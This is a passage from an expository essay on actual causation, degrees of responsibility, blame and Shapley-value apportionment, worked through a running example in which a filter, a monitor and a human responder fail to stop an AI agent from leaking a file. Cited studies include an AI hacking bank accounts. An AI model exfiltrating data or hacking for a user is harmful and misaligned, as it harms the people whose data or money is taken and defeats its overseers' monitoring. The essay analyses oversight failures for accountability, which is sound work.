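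That evidence is fairly easy to get compared with evidence about R, which concerns what the responder would have done. The finding against the monitor also doesn't depend on R. If the responder would have stopped the action, the monitor's failure was a but-for cause. If the responder would have approved it, the monitor's failure is still a cause when D is held at 0. So an investigator can identify the monitor's failure as a cause by establishing that the monitor was silent and that nobody approved anything.

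D belongs in the model only if the responder waited for an alarm. If the responder instead read the agent's actions all night and let this one through, then both failures happened, neither overtook the other, and M OR R is the right equation. Dyrkolbotn's *A scalable approach to causal responsibility* cites a 1995 Florida case, Sanders v. American Body Armor, in which a protective vest malfunctioned. Because there were two bullets, the malfunction was not a but-for cause of the death. It would have been one without the first bullet, and on Dyrkolbotn's account that was enough for factual causation. This reasoning suits overdetermination, but if the first bullet had killed the wearer before the second arrived, it would still count the malfunction as a cause of the death.

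### A cause whose repair would have changed nothing

The table also shows that if the company had repaired only the monitor, the alarm would have sounded, the responder would have approved the action, and the file would still have leaked. In the model without D, each cause under the 2015 version was a minimal repair. But with D included, the monitor's failure is a cause even though repairing it alone would not have prevented the harm.

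The gap arises because the test relies on a case that could not have happened. With M at 0, R at 1 and D held at 0, somebody asks a responder who approves everything and gets no approval. Dyrkolbotn calls such interventions "miracles", because they contradict the expert knowledge built into the model, and argues that they lead to blaming too many things. Dyrkolbotn proposes allowing miracles when detecting preemption, but changing only the variables that agents control directly when finding causes. In the leak, those variables are F, M and R, and changing only them recovers the minimal repairs, {F} and {M, R}.

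As Maudlin (2004) points out, we often want to know causes so that we can prevent similar events. For that purpose, "the monitor's failure caused the leak" is poor guidance. If the filter fails 1 time in 100 and the monitor 1 time in 10, as in the original example, but the responder approves everything, then the monitoring layer never works and harm gets through on 100 attempts in 10,000. A perfect monitor would leave that figure at 100, while a responder who failed only 1 time in 10 would reduce it to 19, even with the old monitor. The responder's defect is therefore the one to repair first, even though it played no part in the leak.

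This does not make the responder's defect a cause of what happened. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* describes a preempted cause as one that would become a but-for cause if something else changed. In its example, Billy's throw becomes a but-for cause if Suzy does not throw. Similarly, the responder's defect would become a but-for cause of the leak if the monitor were repaired. An investigator should therefore report both that the monitor's silence let the action through and which repairs would have prevented the leak.

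The monitor's supplier may still object to the word "cause", and now has a better argument. With R at 1, D is NOT M. *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock 2007) describes a murder with the same structure. An assassin poisons a victim's coffee, and a backup would have done it if the assassin had not. We readily say that the assassin killed the victim. But the same equations fit a railway story that Halpern takes from Hall. An engineer flips a switch, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. If we hold "the train took the left-hand track" at its actual value of 0 and undo the flip, the train is on neither track and does not arrive. By this test, flipping the switch caused the arrival, which sounds wrong.

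The supplier can say that the monitor's failure was like the switch, because it determined only whether the action went through unseen or with approval. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that counterfactual accounts get switches wrong because the strategy that lets them handle overdetermination and preemption also produces the wrong verdict on switches. Halpern appeals to normality here: a train that goes down neither track is less normal than what happened. That may fix the verdict in the railway case, but it is also abnormal for a responder who approves everything not to approve this action. The equations alone do not settle whether the monitor resembles the assassin or the switch. The argument against the supplier is that the monitor's job was to raise the alarm, no matter who would answer it.

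### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Legal theory has its own alternative to the but-for test, Richard Wright's NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was needed to make some set of existing conditions sufficient for the outcome. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, call Wright's work on actual causation the most successful and influential of recent years. Dyrkolbotn lists the test among the principles that keep contributors from escaping responsibility under the law.

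The NESS test handles overdetermination easily. In the model without D, the monitor's failure and the responder's failure are each a cause, since either one forms a sufficient set with the filter's failure. Preemption is harder for the test. Even when nobody asked the responder anything, the leak also follows from the filter's failure and the responder's defect, just as a broken bottle follows from Billy's throw.

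Wright answers that the outcome must follow through a sequence of causal laws, each with all its conditions met, and not just by logic. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) turns this into a definition for structural causal models. An event is a direct NESS-cause of an outcome if it and some other actual facts together guarantee the outcome, whatever values the remaining variables take, and those other facts alone do not. An event is a NESS-cause if a chain of direct NESS-causes leads from it to the outcome.

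The model with D now gives the expected result without any miracle. M = 1 is a direct NESS-cause of the leak, because M = 1 and F = 1 together guarantee H = 1, while F = 1 alone does not. The responder's defect can affect H only by making D = 1, but D was 0. The monitor's silence made D 0, and the defect did not contribute to that. So R = 1 is not a NESS-cause of the leak.

The difficulty appears on a night when the monitor works. The alarm sounds, the responder approves, and the file leaks. The alarm was needed for the approval and the approval for the leak, so chaining the two makes the working monitor a NESS-cause of the leak. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers shows that the same reasoning leads to an equally absurd conclusion about an assassin who holds fire, leaving a slower colleague to kill the victim.

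A natural fix is to insist that a cause make a difference. An earlier definition by Beckers and Vennekens required that some alternative to the candidate cause would not have been a NESS-cause of the outcome. This requirement is too strict. It implies that the monitor's failure did not cause the leak on the actual night, because a working monitor would also have been a NESS-cause of it.

Beckers's counterfactual NESS test compares the paths instead. An event is a cause if it is a NESS-cause along some path of variables, and some alternative to it would not have been a NESS-cause along that path or any path that uses only variables from it. The failed monitor acts on H directly. A working monitor would have acted through D, which is not on the direct path, so the failure is a cause. On the night when the monitor works, it acts through D. A failed monitor would have caused the leak along the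 direct path, whose variables are all on the path through D, so the working monitor is not a cause.

These verdicts also depend on how the model is drawn. Suppose the modeller adds a variable S for "the action went through unseen", with S = M and H = F AND (S OR D), and leaves the equation for D unchanged. The failed monitor's path now goes through S, which is not on the working monitor's path, so a working monitor once again counts as a cause of the leak. If D depends on S instead of M, it no longer does. It is hard to see why a company's choice between these two diagrams should matter.

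Beckers argues against the 2015 version by changing the story of the prisoner and the guns. In the original, A loads B's gun but C shoots the prisoner, and the 2015 version does not count the loading as a cause. In the changed story, C shoots only if B does not. If A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, C would not have shot and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved the prisoner, so the 2015 version counts A's loading as part of a cause, although B never fired the gun. Under counterfactual NESS, the loading is not a cause in either story, because the only sufficient set in which the loaded gun is necessary also includes B shooting. I think most readers would agree with Beckers.

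### The reviewer who copies

Counterfactual NESS also disagrees with the 2015 version about the obedient gang and the junior reviewer who always copies the senior. The 2015 version does not count the gang's subordinates or the junior as causes at all. Rosenberg and Glymour report in their review of Halpern's book that he endorses this result.

The problem remains if the junior obeys only some of the time. Suppose the junior copies a wrongful release with probability p and otherwise refuses. When the junior copies, the senior's decision is still the only cause, and when the junior refuses, the refusal does not cause the release. Under Halpern's method for probabilities, the chance that the junior's decision was a cause is therefore zero for every value of p. Yet a junior who had independently decided to release the action would have been part of a cause along with the senior. A reviewer can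 therefore avoid being found part of a cause by copying the senior, even though a company wants a second reviewer to judge independently.

Beckers accepts the example and uses it to argue for changing the definition. The junior's release was enough for the harm, and a refusal would not have been, so the junior's decision is a cause under counterfactual NESS, as it is under the 2001 and 2005 versions. The objection is therefore serious for the 2015 version, but it does not count against structural causal models in general. Rosenberg and Glymour go further. They find no adequate theory of actual causation in the book and hope that Halpern's is never applied in the practice of justice.

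Part of their reason is Halpern's use of normality. In his first proposal, a contingency counts only if it leads to a situation at least as normal as the actual one. To show that Suzy broke the bottle, we had to imagine Billy, an accurate thrower, missing an intact bottle. If that miss is abnormal, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself, but only together with Billy's. Halpern replies that the miss "does not seem so abnormal". Rosenberg and Glymour regard this as assuming whatever the theory needs. They find that his later proposals also fail on the rock-throwing example, which the plain 2015 version handles correctly.

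The criticism of the bottle verdict is convincing, but the same rule gives a useful result for the leak. It would be abnormal for a responder who approves everything not to approve this action, so the monitor's failure alone no longer passes the test. A night when both the monitor and the responder do their jobs is normal, so {M, R}, the pair a company would have had to repair, becomes a joint cause again.

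### The catcher in front of the wall

Preemption also happens when safeguards succeed. In a puzzle from McDermott's *Redundant causation* (1995), a fielder catches a ball in front of a high, thick wall, and a window is behind the wall. Did the catch prevent the window from breaking?

Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, finds both answers tempting. The ball never reached the wall, so the wall did nothing and the fielder must have saved the window. But the wall kept the window safe whatever the fielder did. A similar puzzle arises when two opaque objects are placed one above the other in sunlight and either alone would cast the same shadow. The lower one stops no light, because none reaches it, but the ground would still be dark without the upper one.

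This case has the same structure as the monitoring layer's. Let K be 1 if the wall actually stops the ball, so that K = (NOT caught) AND (wall solid). The window is safe if the fielder catches the ball or K is 1. If we hold K at its actual value of 0 and remove the catch, the window breaks, so on the 2015 version the catch, but not the wall, is a cause of the window's safety. But in this contingency the ball gets past a solid wall, and people disagree about whether to take that possibility seriously. Lewis adopts a suggestion from John Collins, who wrote "Preemptive Prevention", that our answers vary with how far-fetched we find the idea of the ball getting past the wall. On Lewis's account, someone willing to consider such possibilities may say that the catch saved the window, and someone who ignores them may deny it.

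Ned Hall's example has a less reliable backup. Two fighter pilots, Billy and Hillary, escort a bomber, and Billy shoots down an enemy interceptor that Hillary would have shot down if he had failed. Hall argues that Billy's action is a cause of the bombing that followed, just as it would have been without Hillary, because her presence only adds an alternative that plays no active part. Hall's answer is easier to accept here because an interceptor slipping past two pilots is much easier to imagine than a ball passing through a thick wall. Hitchcock suspects that such judgements rest on various conflicting considerations rather than a single coherent concept.

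A company that wants to know what its filter has achieved will learn more from the backup's failure rate than from intuitions about which safeguard deserves the credit. Suppose the filter blocks 100 attempts. The monitoring layer behind it works only if both its monitor and its responder work, and each fails independently on 1 attempt in 10. Without the filter, that layer would have stopped about 81 of the attempts, and about 19 would have leaked. A supplier who advertises 100 leaks prevented is counting every attempt the filter blocked, which overstates the difference the filter made by a factor of about five.

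## Degrees of responsibility and blame

Repairing the filter alone would have prevented the leak, but repairing the monitor would have prevented it only if someone had also switched on the responder's pager. A list of causes does not show how close each failure came to making the difference. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this closeness with a number between 0 and 1.

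### Counting the other changes

An event that is not a cause of an outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. If the event is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on the event. For a but-for cause nothing else has to change, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

In the eleven-voter election, each winning vote has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the result is 6–5. If the result is 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has degree 1/6. In an election won 1001–0, each vote has degree 1/501.

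In the running example, H = F AND (M OR R), and all three safeguards failed. The filter's failure has degree 1. The monitor's failure has degree 1/2, because one other thing, the pager, has to change before the leak depends on the monitor. The responder's failure has degree 1/2 for the same reason.

These three numbers add up to 2, so they are not shares of the leak. If ten independent layers all fail, the total is 10, because each failure has degree 1. The definition doesn't support the conclusion that the filter bore half the responsibility, though someone who read "filter 1, monitor 1/2, responder 1/2" in an incident report might draw it.

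The number also depends on what other people did. If the pager had been on, the monitor's failure would have had degree 1. Because the pager was off, the degree is 1/2, although the monitor behaved the same way. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law often rejects this reduction, since a defendant's responsibility does not shrink just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

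Engineers can also apply degree of responsibility to successes. Suppose the agent tries to send the file and all three safeguards work. The file stays inside if the filter works, or if the monitor and the responder both do. It takes one other failure to make any of the three decisive, so each has degree 1/2 for the file's safety. Chockler and Halpern propose using this measure to test fault tolerance. In their test, no component should have a high degree of responsibility for a system's good behaviour, because a component with degree 1 is a single point of failure.

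The formula ignores the size of a contribution. To account for it, Chockler and Halpern suggest giving each variable a weight, and dividing an event's weight by the sum of that weight and the weights of the other changes needed. In their example, two people dump 900 and 100 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999 pounds, and it collapses. If either load alone had been enough to break the porch, the weighted formula would give 0.9 and 0.1. But either person could have prevented the collapse by staying away, so no other change is needed and both get 1, which means that weights only help when the harm was overdetermined.

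### A defect that played no part

The 2004 formula is for the original Halpern-Pearl definition. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) gives a different formula for the 2015 version. An event's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the number of variables in the cause plus the number held fixed, using the smallest such total for any cause that includes the event. The monitor and the responder form a joint cause of two variables with nothing held fixed, so each still has degree 1/2. A vote in the 11–0 election is part of a joint cause of six votes, so it still has degree 1/6.

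The two rules give different degrees of responsibility in cases of preemption. In the model with D, the responder acts only after an alarm, and the leak depends on the monitor once we hold D at its actual value of 0 (no approval). The 2004 rule counts only variables whose values change, and D keeps its actual value, so the monitor's failure has degree 1. The rule for the 2015 version counts variables held fixed the same as variables changed, so the monitor's failure has degree 1/2.

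| Failure | Without D, either rule | With D, 2004 rule | With D, rule for the 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monitor | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Responder | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Chockler and Halpern themselves give two answers to this. In their introduction, Suzy, whose rock reached the bottle first, has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In their worked example her degree is 1, but it returns to 1/2 if we refuse to consider a case in which Billy throws accurately and still misses. Likewise, under the 2004 rule, the degree for the monitor's failure returns to 1/2 if we refuse to consider a case in which a responder who approves everything somehow does not approve this action.

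A degree of 1/2 correctly reflects that the company needed a second repair, but it depends on a defect in the responder that played no part in the leak. If the responder had been sound, the monitor's failure would have been a but-for cause with degree 1. The monitor's supplier could therefore halve its degree of responsibility by showing that the responder would have approved the action anyway, a claim about something that never happened. An investigator who reports 1/2 should also name the untested defect that the figure depends on.

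### Blame as expected responsibility

Degrees of responsibility take the facts as known. People have to act before they know them, so Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected:

degree of blame = the sum, over all the situations the agent considers possible, of (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in it).

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and the rest hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

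Suppose a responder decides to leave the pager off for the night. The responder believes that the filter fails with probability 0.1 and that the monitor independently fails with probability 0.2. We first use the model without D.

- The filter fails and the monitor works, with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The dead pager is then a but-for cause, with degree 1.
- Both fail, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The dead pager then has degree 1/2.
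- If the filter works, there is no leak to be responsible for.

The degree of blame is 0.08 + 0.02/2 = 0.09. If the monitor instead fails whenever the filter does, only the case where both fail remains, with probability 0.1, and the degree of blame is 0.1/2 = 0.05. In the model with D, the dead pager has no responsibility when the monitor is silent, so the two degrees of blame become 0.08 and 0.

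Blame can therefore fall on someone whose action turned out not to be a cause. Halpern applies this to the smaller of two polluters, whose 60 kilograms were not part of any cause on the 2015 version when 80 were enough to kill the fish. If that company had thought the other equally likely to dump 0, 50 or 100 kilograms, its degree of blame would be 1/3, because its own 60 would have been decisive only if the other dumped 50.

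The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs are used and when they were held. A doctor who had never heard of a drug's side effects has no blame for a death from those effects if judged by the doctor's own beliefs. A lawyer would argue for using the beliefs the doctor should have had after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. Using beliefs formed after the event gives a third result. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from Glenn Shafer, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the spraying caused it is 1 in 3. Hindsight has an even larger effect on the responder's blame. With the pager off, the file leaks whenever the filter fails, so learning of the leak raises the expected responsibility from 0.09 to 0.9. An inquiry judging the decision has to use the smaller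 number, even though it will know about the leak.

### Whether expecting failure is an excuse

There is a case for lowering the responder's blame from 0.09 to 0.05 because the monitor shares the filter's blind spots, though it may seem wrong to do so for that reason alone. If the monitor is always silent when the filter fails, a working pager would never have prevented a leak, and it is reasonable to blame people less for omitting precautions that they rightly believed to be useless.

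In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner measure an action's blameworthiness by how much more likely it makes the harm than an alternative would have. If the filter and monitor fail independently, a leak has probability 0.1 with the pager off and 0.02 with it on, so leaving it off has blameworthiness 0.08. If the monitor fails whenever the filter does, a leak has probability 0.1 either way, so the blameworthiness is 0.

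They also reduce blame when the alternative is costly, because we do not usually blame someone for refusing to die to save another person. They multiply the difference in probability by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of the alternative and N sets how much costs matter. If a night on call has a cost of a quarter of N, the responder's 0.08 becomes 0.06. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest result among the available alternatives. It does not depend on intention, which they treat as a separate part of moral responsibility.

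Agents may each bear little blame for a shared failure if they all expect one another to fail. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen whose stocks will collapse if more than a couple of them overfish. If each justifiably believes that all the others will overfish, each has very little blameworthiness, and the total may be far below 1, which they call "somewhat disconcerting". Treated as a single agent, the fishermen have blameworthiness close to 1, because together they could have saved the stocks. Later work uses the Shapley value to divide such group blame among the members. Similarly, teams that run AI safeguards could each bear little blame for harm if each justifiably believed that the others' safeguards would not work.

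Part of the problem comes from considering too few alternatives. A responder who knows that the monitor shares the filter's blind spots can report it. Suppose that a report would have led the company to install a monitor that fails independently of the filter. Reporting the fault and leaving the pager on would then have reduced the probability of a leak from 0.1 to 0.02, so the responder's blameworthiness is 0.08 again. Responders who know about the shared blind spots are excused for the dead pager but blameworthy for not reporting the fault. This seems to me the best answer to the question, although it applies only to people who had someone to report to.

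Another answer is to judge the agent by the beliefs it ought to act on, whatever it actually expected. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) considers an AI system that decides clear cases itself and refers uncertain ones to a human. Suppose the system wrongly decides a case without referring it, and the human would have made the same mistake. The paper still holds the system and the designer of the referral mechanism responsible, because a responsible system should always assume that asking a human might help. By that standard, the monitor's supplier could not use the fact that the pager was off as an excuse. This is a sensible rule for designing safeguards, but it assigns responsibility by stipulation, and it treats a referral that could have prevented the harm the same as one that could not.

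Beckers objects to the measure based on the probability of harm for a similar reason. If every member of a firing squad is sure that the others will shoot, no one's shot makes the death more likely, so nobody is responsible under that measure. On Beckers's account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome by the counterfactual NESS test, and the agent believed that another action would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. Each marksman is therefore responsible, because he could have made himself less likely to cause the death by holding fire.

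Agents have to consider the probability of the outcome before the probability of causing it. Under an earlier theory by Braham and van Hees, they need only minimise their chance of causing the harm. Beckers objects with the example of an assassin who can turn on one of two switches wired to a bomb. Turning it on raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, but lowers the chance that the assassin's choice causes it from 0.6 to 0.4. Minimising the chance of causing the explosion would therefore mean turning the switch on, although the assassin should clearly leave it off.

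Beckers turns these conditions into a degree of responsibility. The degree is the increase in the probability of harm plus α times the increase in the probability of causing it, where α sets how much causation matters. In the model without D, a dead pager is a cause of the harm whenever the filter fails, and a working pager never is. The responder's degree is therefore 0.08 + 0.1α if the failures are independent, and 0.1α if the monitor fails whenever the filter does. Expecting correlated failures thus lowers the responder's responsibility without eliminating it.

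This solution does not cover preemption. If the responder was waiting for an alarm that never came, the dead pager did not cause the leak, so the responder is not responsible, whatever the responder believed. Beckers says the same of an assassin whose bullet arrives too late, but adds that the act is still blameworthy. So a careless responder can escape responsibility because the monitor happened to fail that night. The degree of blame, which is 0.08 in this model if the failures are independent, does not depend on whether the monitor actually failed.

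### Agents that would have tried again

An AI agent usually makes a series of decisions, and the later ones depend on how the earlier ones turned out. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies such decisions in a standard model of several agents acting over time with incomplete information.

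In one example, an assassin poisons a victim's water at the first of two chances, and would have poisoned it at the second if it had still been clean. The original formula gives the assassin a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the death depends on the first poisoning only if we hold the second action at "does not poison". An assassin who would have given up after one attempt gets 1. Similarly, an AI agent that emails the file, and would have uploaded it if the email had failed, gets half the degree of responsibility of an agent that would have stopped after the email. Triantafyllou and colleagues find this perverse. Their formula does not count an agent's own fallback actions, so both assassins get 1. It also takes a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome, counting a cause as 0 if it involves none of the agent's actions, whereas the original formula uses only the cause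 that gives the agent the highest degree of responsibility.

They also change the definition of a cause. Suppose a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The bodyguard chooses the water, and an assassin who is watching poisons the wine. All three Halpern-Pearl versions count the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because if the poison is held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. A company is in the same position if it puts its only filter on email and the agent then uploads the file instead.

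Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this verdict by requiring the cause and the contingency together to be minimal. The poisoning passes the but-for test on its own, so the bodyguard's choice is excluded. They also require each agent whose action is part of the cause to have the same information in the imagined case as in the actual one. If an agent acted because of what it saw, and would have seen something else in the imagined case, its action counts as part of the contingency.

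To find out how much these changes matter, they simulated a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes. For each deck size from four to eight cards, they took 50 games that one team failed to win and searched for sets of plays that would have changed the result. In at least half of the six-card games, the 2015 version wrongly counted two or more of the team's 12 plays as parts of causes, by the test of what the player would have known. Applying the but-for test to groups of plays produced three or more such errors. Correcting the causes changed the two players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest combined change in any game was 50% to 112%, depending on the formula.

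In one 0–0 draw with five cards, their definition found 19 combinations of cause and contingency. The search required complete knowledge of every random event and of each player's decision rule, and those rules were short and simple. An investigator rarely knows that much about a modern AI agent. The experiment shows that the choice of definition can greatly change the numbers, but it can't show which numbers are right.

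### How people assign responsibility

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) compared these ideas with people's judgements of teams that had lost. Some team members were complements, so both had to succeed for either to contribute, and others were substitutes, so one success was enough. Across three experiments, people assigned more blame to a member who failed when a complement had succeeded than when a substitute had. This fits the formula, since fewer other changes are needed to make a member decisive when a complement has succeeded. But people also responded to the number of ways in which a member could have become decisive, and the formula uses only the way that needs the fewest changes. In the 11–0 election, 252 groups of five voters could make a given vote decisive by switching, and the formula would give the same result if there were only one.

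What people expected of one another matters too. Beckers discusses experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado in which two people's actions led to an outcome. When either action was enough, participants held the person who acted as usual more responsible than the person who acted out of character. When both actions were needed, they held the person who acted out of character more responsible. The degree of responsibility cannot explain this difference, because it is 1/2 for both people in the first case and 1 for both in the second, but the rise in the probability of harm can. Suppose that one assassin shoots 9 times in 10 and another 1 time in 10, that either shot would kill, and that on this occasion both shoot. Given what each expected of the other, the reliable assassin raised the probability of death by 0.9 and the unreliable one by only 0.1. If the killing needed both shots, these figures would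 be reversed.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies on harm involving an AI system. In the basic story, a user tells an AI to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100. In the first study, 50 people gave the AI an average rating of 80 and the user 42 for causing the losses. The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In the table, "likely without" is how likely participants thought the losses would have been without that party's contribution.

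| What the AI decided | Caused it: user / AI | Blame: user / AI | Likely without: user / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user ordered the hacking | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 | 24 / 22 |
| The means | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 | 41 / 19 |
| The goal and the means | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 | 48 / 29 |

Carro and Lagnado did not set out to test the formula, but the first row fits it poorly. Participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely if either the user or the AI had been absent, so a measure based only on what would have happened in those cases should treat the two alike. But participants blamed the user almost twice as much, which Carro and Lagnado attributed to the AI's apparent lack of autonomy. When they swapped the roles, so that an AI ordered the hacking and a human carried it out, participants again blamed the human more.

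People also seem to partly divide responsibility among those involved, although nobody asked them to make their ratings add up to 100. The fourth study added a developer who had either ignored the results of safety tests or never run them. Participants gave the developer about 80 for causing the losses, and when the AI had chosen the means, their ratings of the user fell. Under the formula, adding another necessary contributor would leave the user's degree of responsibility at 1.

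In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. This description cut the user's causal rating from 51 to 25 when the AI had chosen the means. They report that it also lowered the AI's rating from 80 to 69, but 69 is the rating for the language model alone, and the tool received 78. The clearest effect was therefore on the user's rating. An incident report that lists a system's components separately may lead readers to blame the user less, even if it describes the same events.

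## Dividing blame with the Shapley value

The degrees of responsibility for the leak add up to 2, so a company that wants to divide the blame for one leak among three failures needs another method. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. Here it divides the harm among the failures.

### The leak in six orders

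Calculating the Shapley value requires knowing the harm for every combination of failures. Let v(S) be the harm when the failures in the set S occur and the other safeguards work. For the leak, H = F AND (M OR R), so v(S) is 1 if S contains F and at least one of M and R, and 0 otherwise.

We start with three working safeguards and let them fail one at a time. When the harm goes from 0 to 1, we assign all the blame for the leak to the latest failure. A failure's Shapley value is its average share of the blame over all possible orders.

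| Order of arrival | Failure that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| F, M, R | M |
| F, R, M | R |
| M, F, R | F |
| M, R, F | F |
| R, F, M | F |
| R, M, F | F |

The filter's share is 4/6, or 2/3, and the monitor and the responder get 1/6 each. The orders are used only for averaging and don't represent the sequence of events on the night of the leak.

With n failures there are n! orders. Grouping them by the set S that arrives before failure i gives the usual formula:

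share of i = the sum, over all sets S without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The number of sets doubles with each extra failure, so investigators of large systems have to estimate the value by sampling.

We could also start with every safeguard broken and repair them one at a time. *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024) sets up the game this way, with possible interventions as the players and the likelihood of correcting the fault as the value. Each safeguard gets the same share of blame for the leak as before, because the failure that brings about the harm in one order is the one whose repair ends it in the reverse order.

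### Why these shares and no others

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole harm, meaning v of all the failures minus v of none.
- Symmetry: two failures get equal shares if they make the same difference to every set of the others.
- Nullity: a failure that never makes a difference gets nothing.
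- Linearity: if the harm is the sum of two harms, such as a fine and the cost of notifying customers, each share is the sum of the shares in the two.

The leak shows why only one division of blame meets these conditions. F, M and R are each 0 or 1, so H = FM + FR − FMR. The term FM represents a harm that occurs only if the filter and the monitor both fail. The responder makes no difference to it and gets 0, while the other two are symmetric and get 1/2 each. In the same way, FR gives 1/2 each to the filter and the responder, and FMR gives 1/3 to all three. By linearity, we can add the shares from FM and FR and subtract those from FMR. The filter gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the monitor gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The argument works for any harm, because we can write any v as a weighted sum of such products.

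### What a share leaves out

If three independent layers all failed, each completes the harm in a third of the possible orders of failure, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, although each has a degree of responsibility of 1. With ten layers, the shares fall to 1/10 while the degrees of responsibility stay at 1. A supplier of one of the ten could truthfully report a 10% share of the blame, even though its product would have prevented the harm if it had worked.

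The shares also don't distinguish failures that were all needed from failures that were each enough. Two defects in one layer, either of which disables it, get 1/2 each, and so do two layers that both had to fail. For the file with two ways out, where H = (E AND G) OR U, the upload filter gets 2/3 and the two email checks get 1/6 each. The shares for the leak were the same, but repairing the filter alone would have stopped the leak, while no single repair would have kept this file inside. The shares match because swapping every AND with an OR turns one problem into the other and, by the reversal of orders described above, leaves the Shapley value unchanged. An investigator who reports shares should therefore also report the minimal repairs.

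The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf used to study weighted voting, averages over sets of failures instead of orders. A failure's index is the proportion of sets of the other failures for which adding it changes the outcome from no harm to harm. For the filter, there are four such sets to check: the empty set, {M}, {R} and {M, R}. Adding the filter's failure changes the outcome for all but the empty set, so its index is 3/4. Adding the monitor's failure changes the outcome only for {F}, so its index is 1/4, as is the responder's. The total is 5/4. For three independent layers that all failed, each index is 1/4 and the total is 3/4. The indices are not shares of a whole, because they need not add up to 1.

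Unlike the degree of responsibility, the index counts every way in which a failure could have been decisive. People also seem to take these into account when they judge losing teams. In the 11–0 election, a given vote would be decisive in 252 of the 1,024 ways the other ten people could have voted, so its index is about 0.25.

### The same numbers in reliability engineering

Engineers use both measures under other names. In 1975 Barlow and Proschan defined a component's importance as the probability that its failure is the one that brings the system down. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Computing system signatures through reliability functions*, explain that this probability equals the Shapley value if the components' lifetimes are independent and follow the same continuous distribution. All orders of failure are then equally likely, as assumed in the table of six orders.

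They also give a shortcut due to Guillermo Owen, which we can check on the leak. If the safeguards fail with probabilities f, m and r, the probability of a leak is f(m + r − mr). A safeguard's Shapley value is the rate of change of this probability with respect to the safeguard's own failure probability, averaged over q from 0 to 1 with all three failure probabilities set to q. For f, the rate is m + r − mr, which becomes 2q − q², and the average is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. For the monitor, the rate is f(1 − r), which becomes q − q², and the average is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

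At q = 1/2, the same expressions give 3/4 and 1/4, which are the Banzhaf indices. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) notes that reliability theorists call this index the Birnbaum structural measure of importance. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) draws the same contrast between Birnbaum's measure, which fixes the components' reliability at one half, and Barlow and Proschan's, which averages over every value from 0 to 1.

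Neither assumption is realistic for safeguards with known failure rates. If the filter fails 1 time in 100 and the other two each fail 1 time in 10, the rates of change are 0.19 for the filter and 0.009 for the monitor. Multiplying 0.009 by the monitor's failure rate shows that a perfect monitor would prevent 9 leaks in 10,000 attempts. These figures are more useful than 2/3 and 1/6 for deciding what to repair.

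The importances can also differ from the Shapley values when failures are correlated, a case that *On the extensions of Barlow-Proschan importance index and system signature* (2011) works out. Suppose that whatever breaks the filter always breaks the monitor a moment later, and that the responder is equally likely to fail before or after them. If the responder fails first, the filter's failure brings the system down; otherwise, the monitor's failure does. The importances are now 1/2 for the filter, 1/2 for the monitor and 0 for the responder, although the equation for harm has not changed.

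### Blindness to preemption

In the model with D, where the responder acts only after an alarm, the responder's defect is not part of any cause of the leak, but its Shapley value is still 1/6.

The calculation uses only v. The models with and without D give the same harm for every combination of failures, so they have the same v and therefore the same shares.

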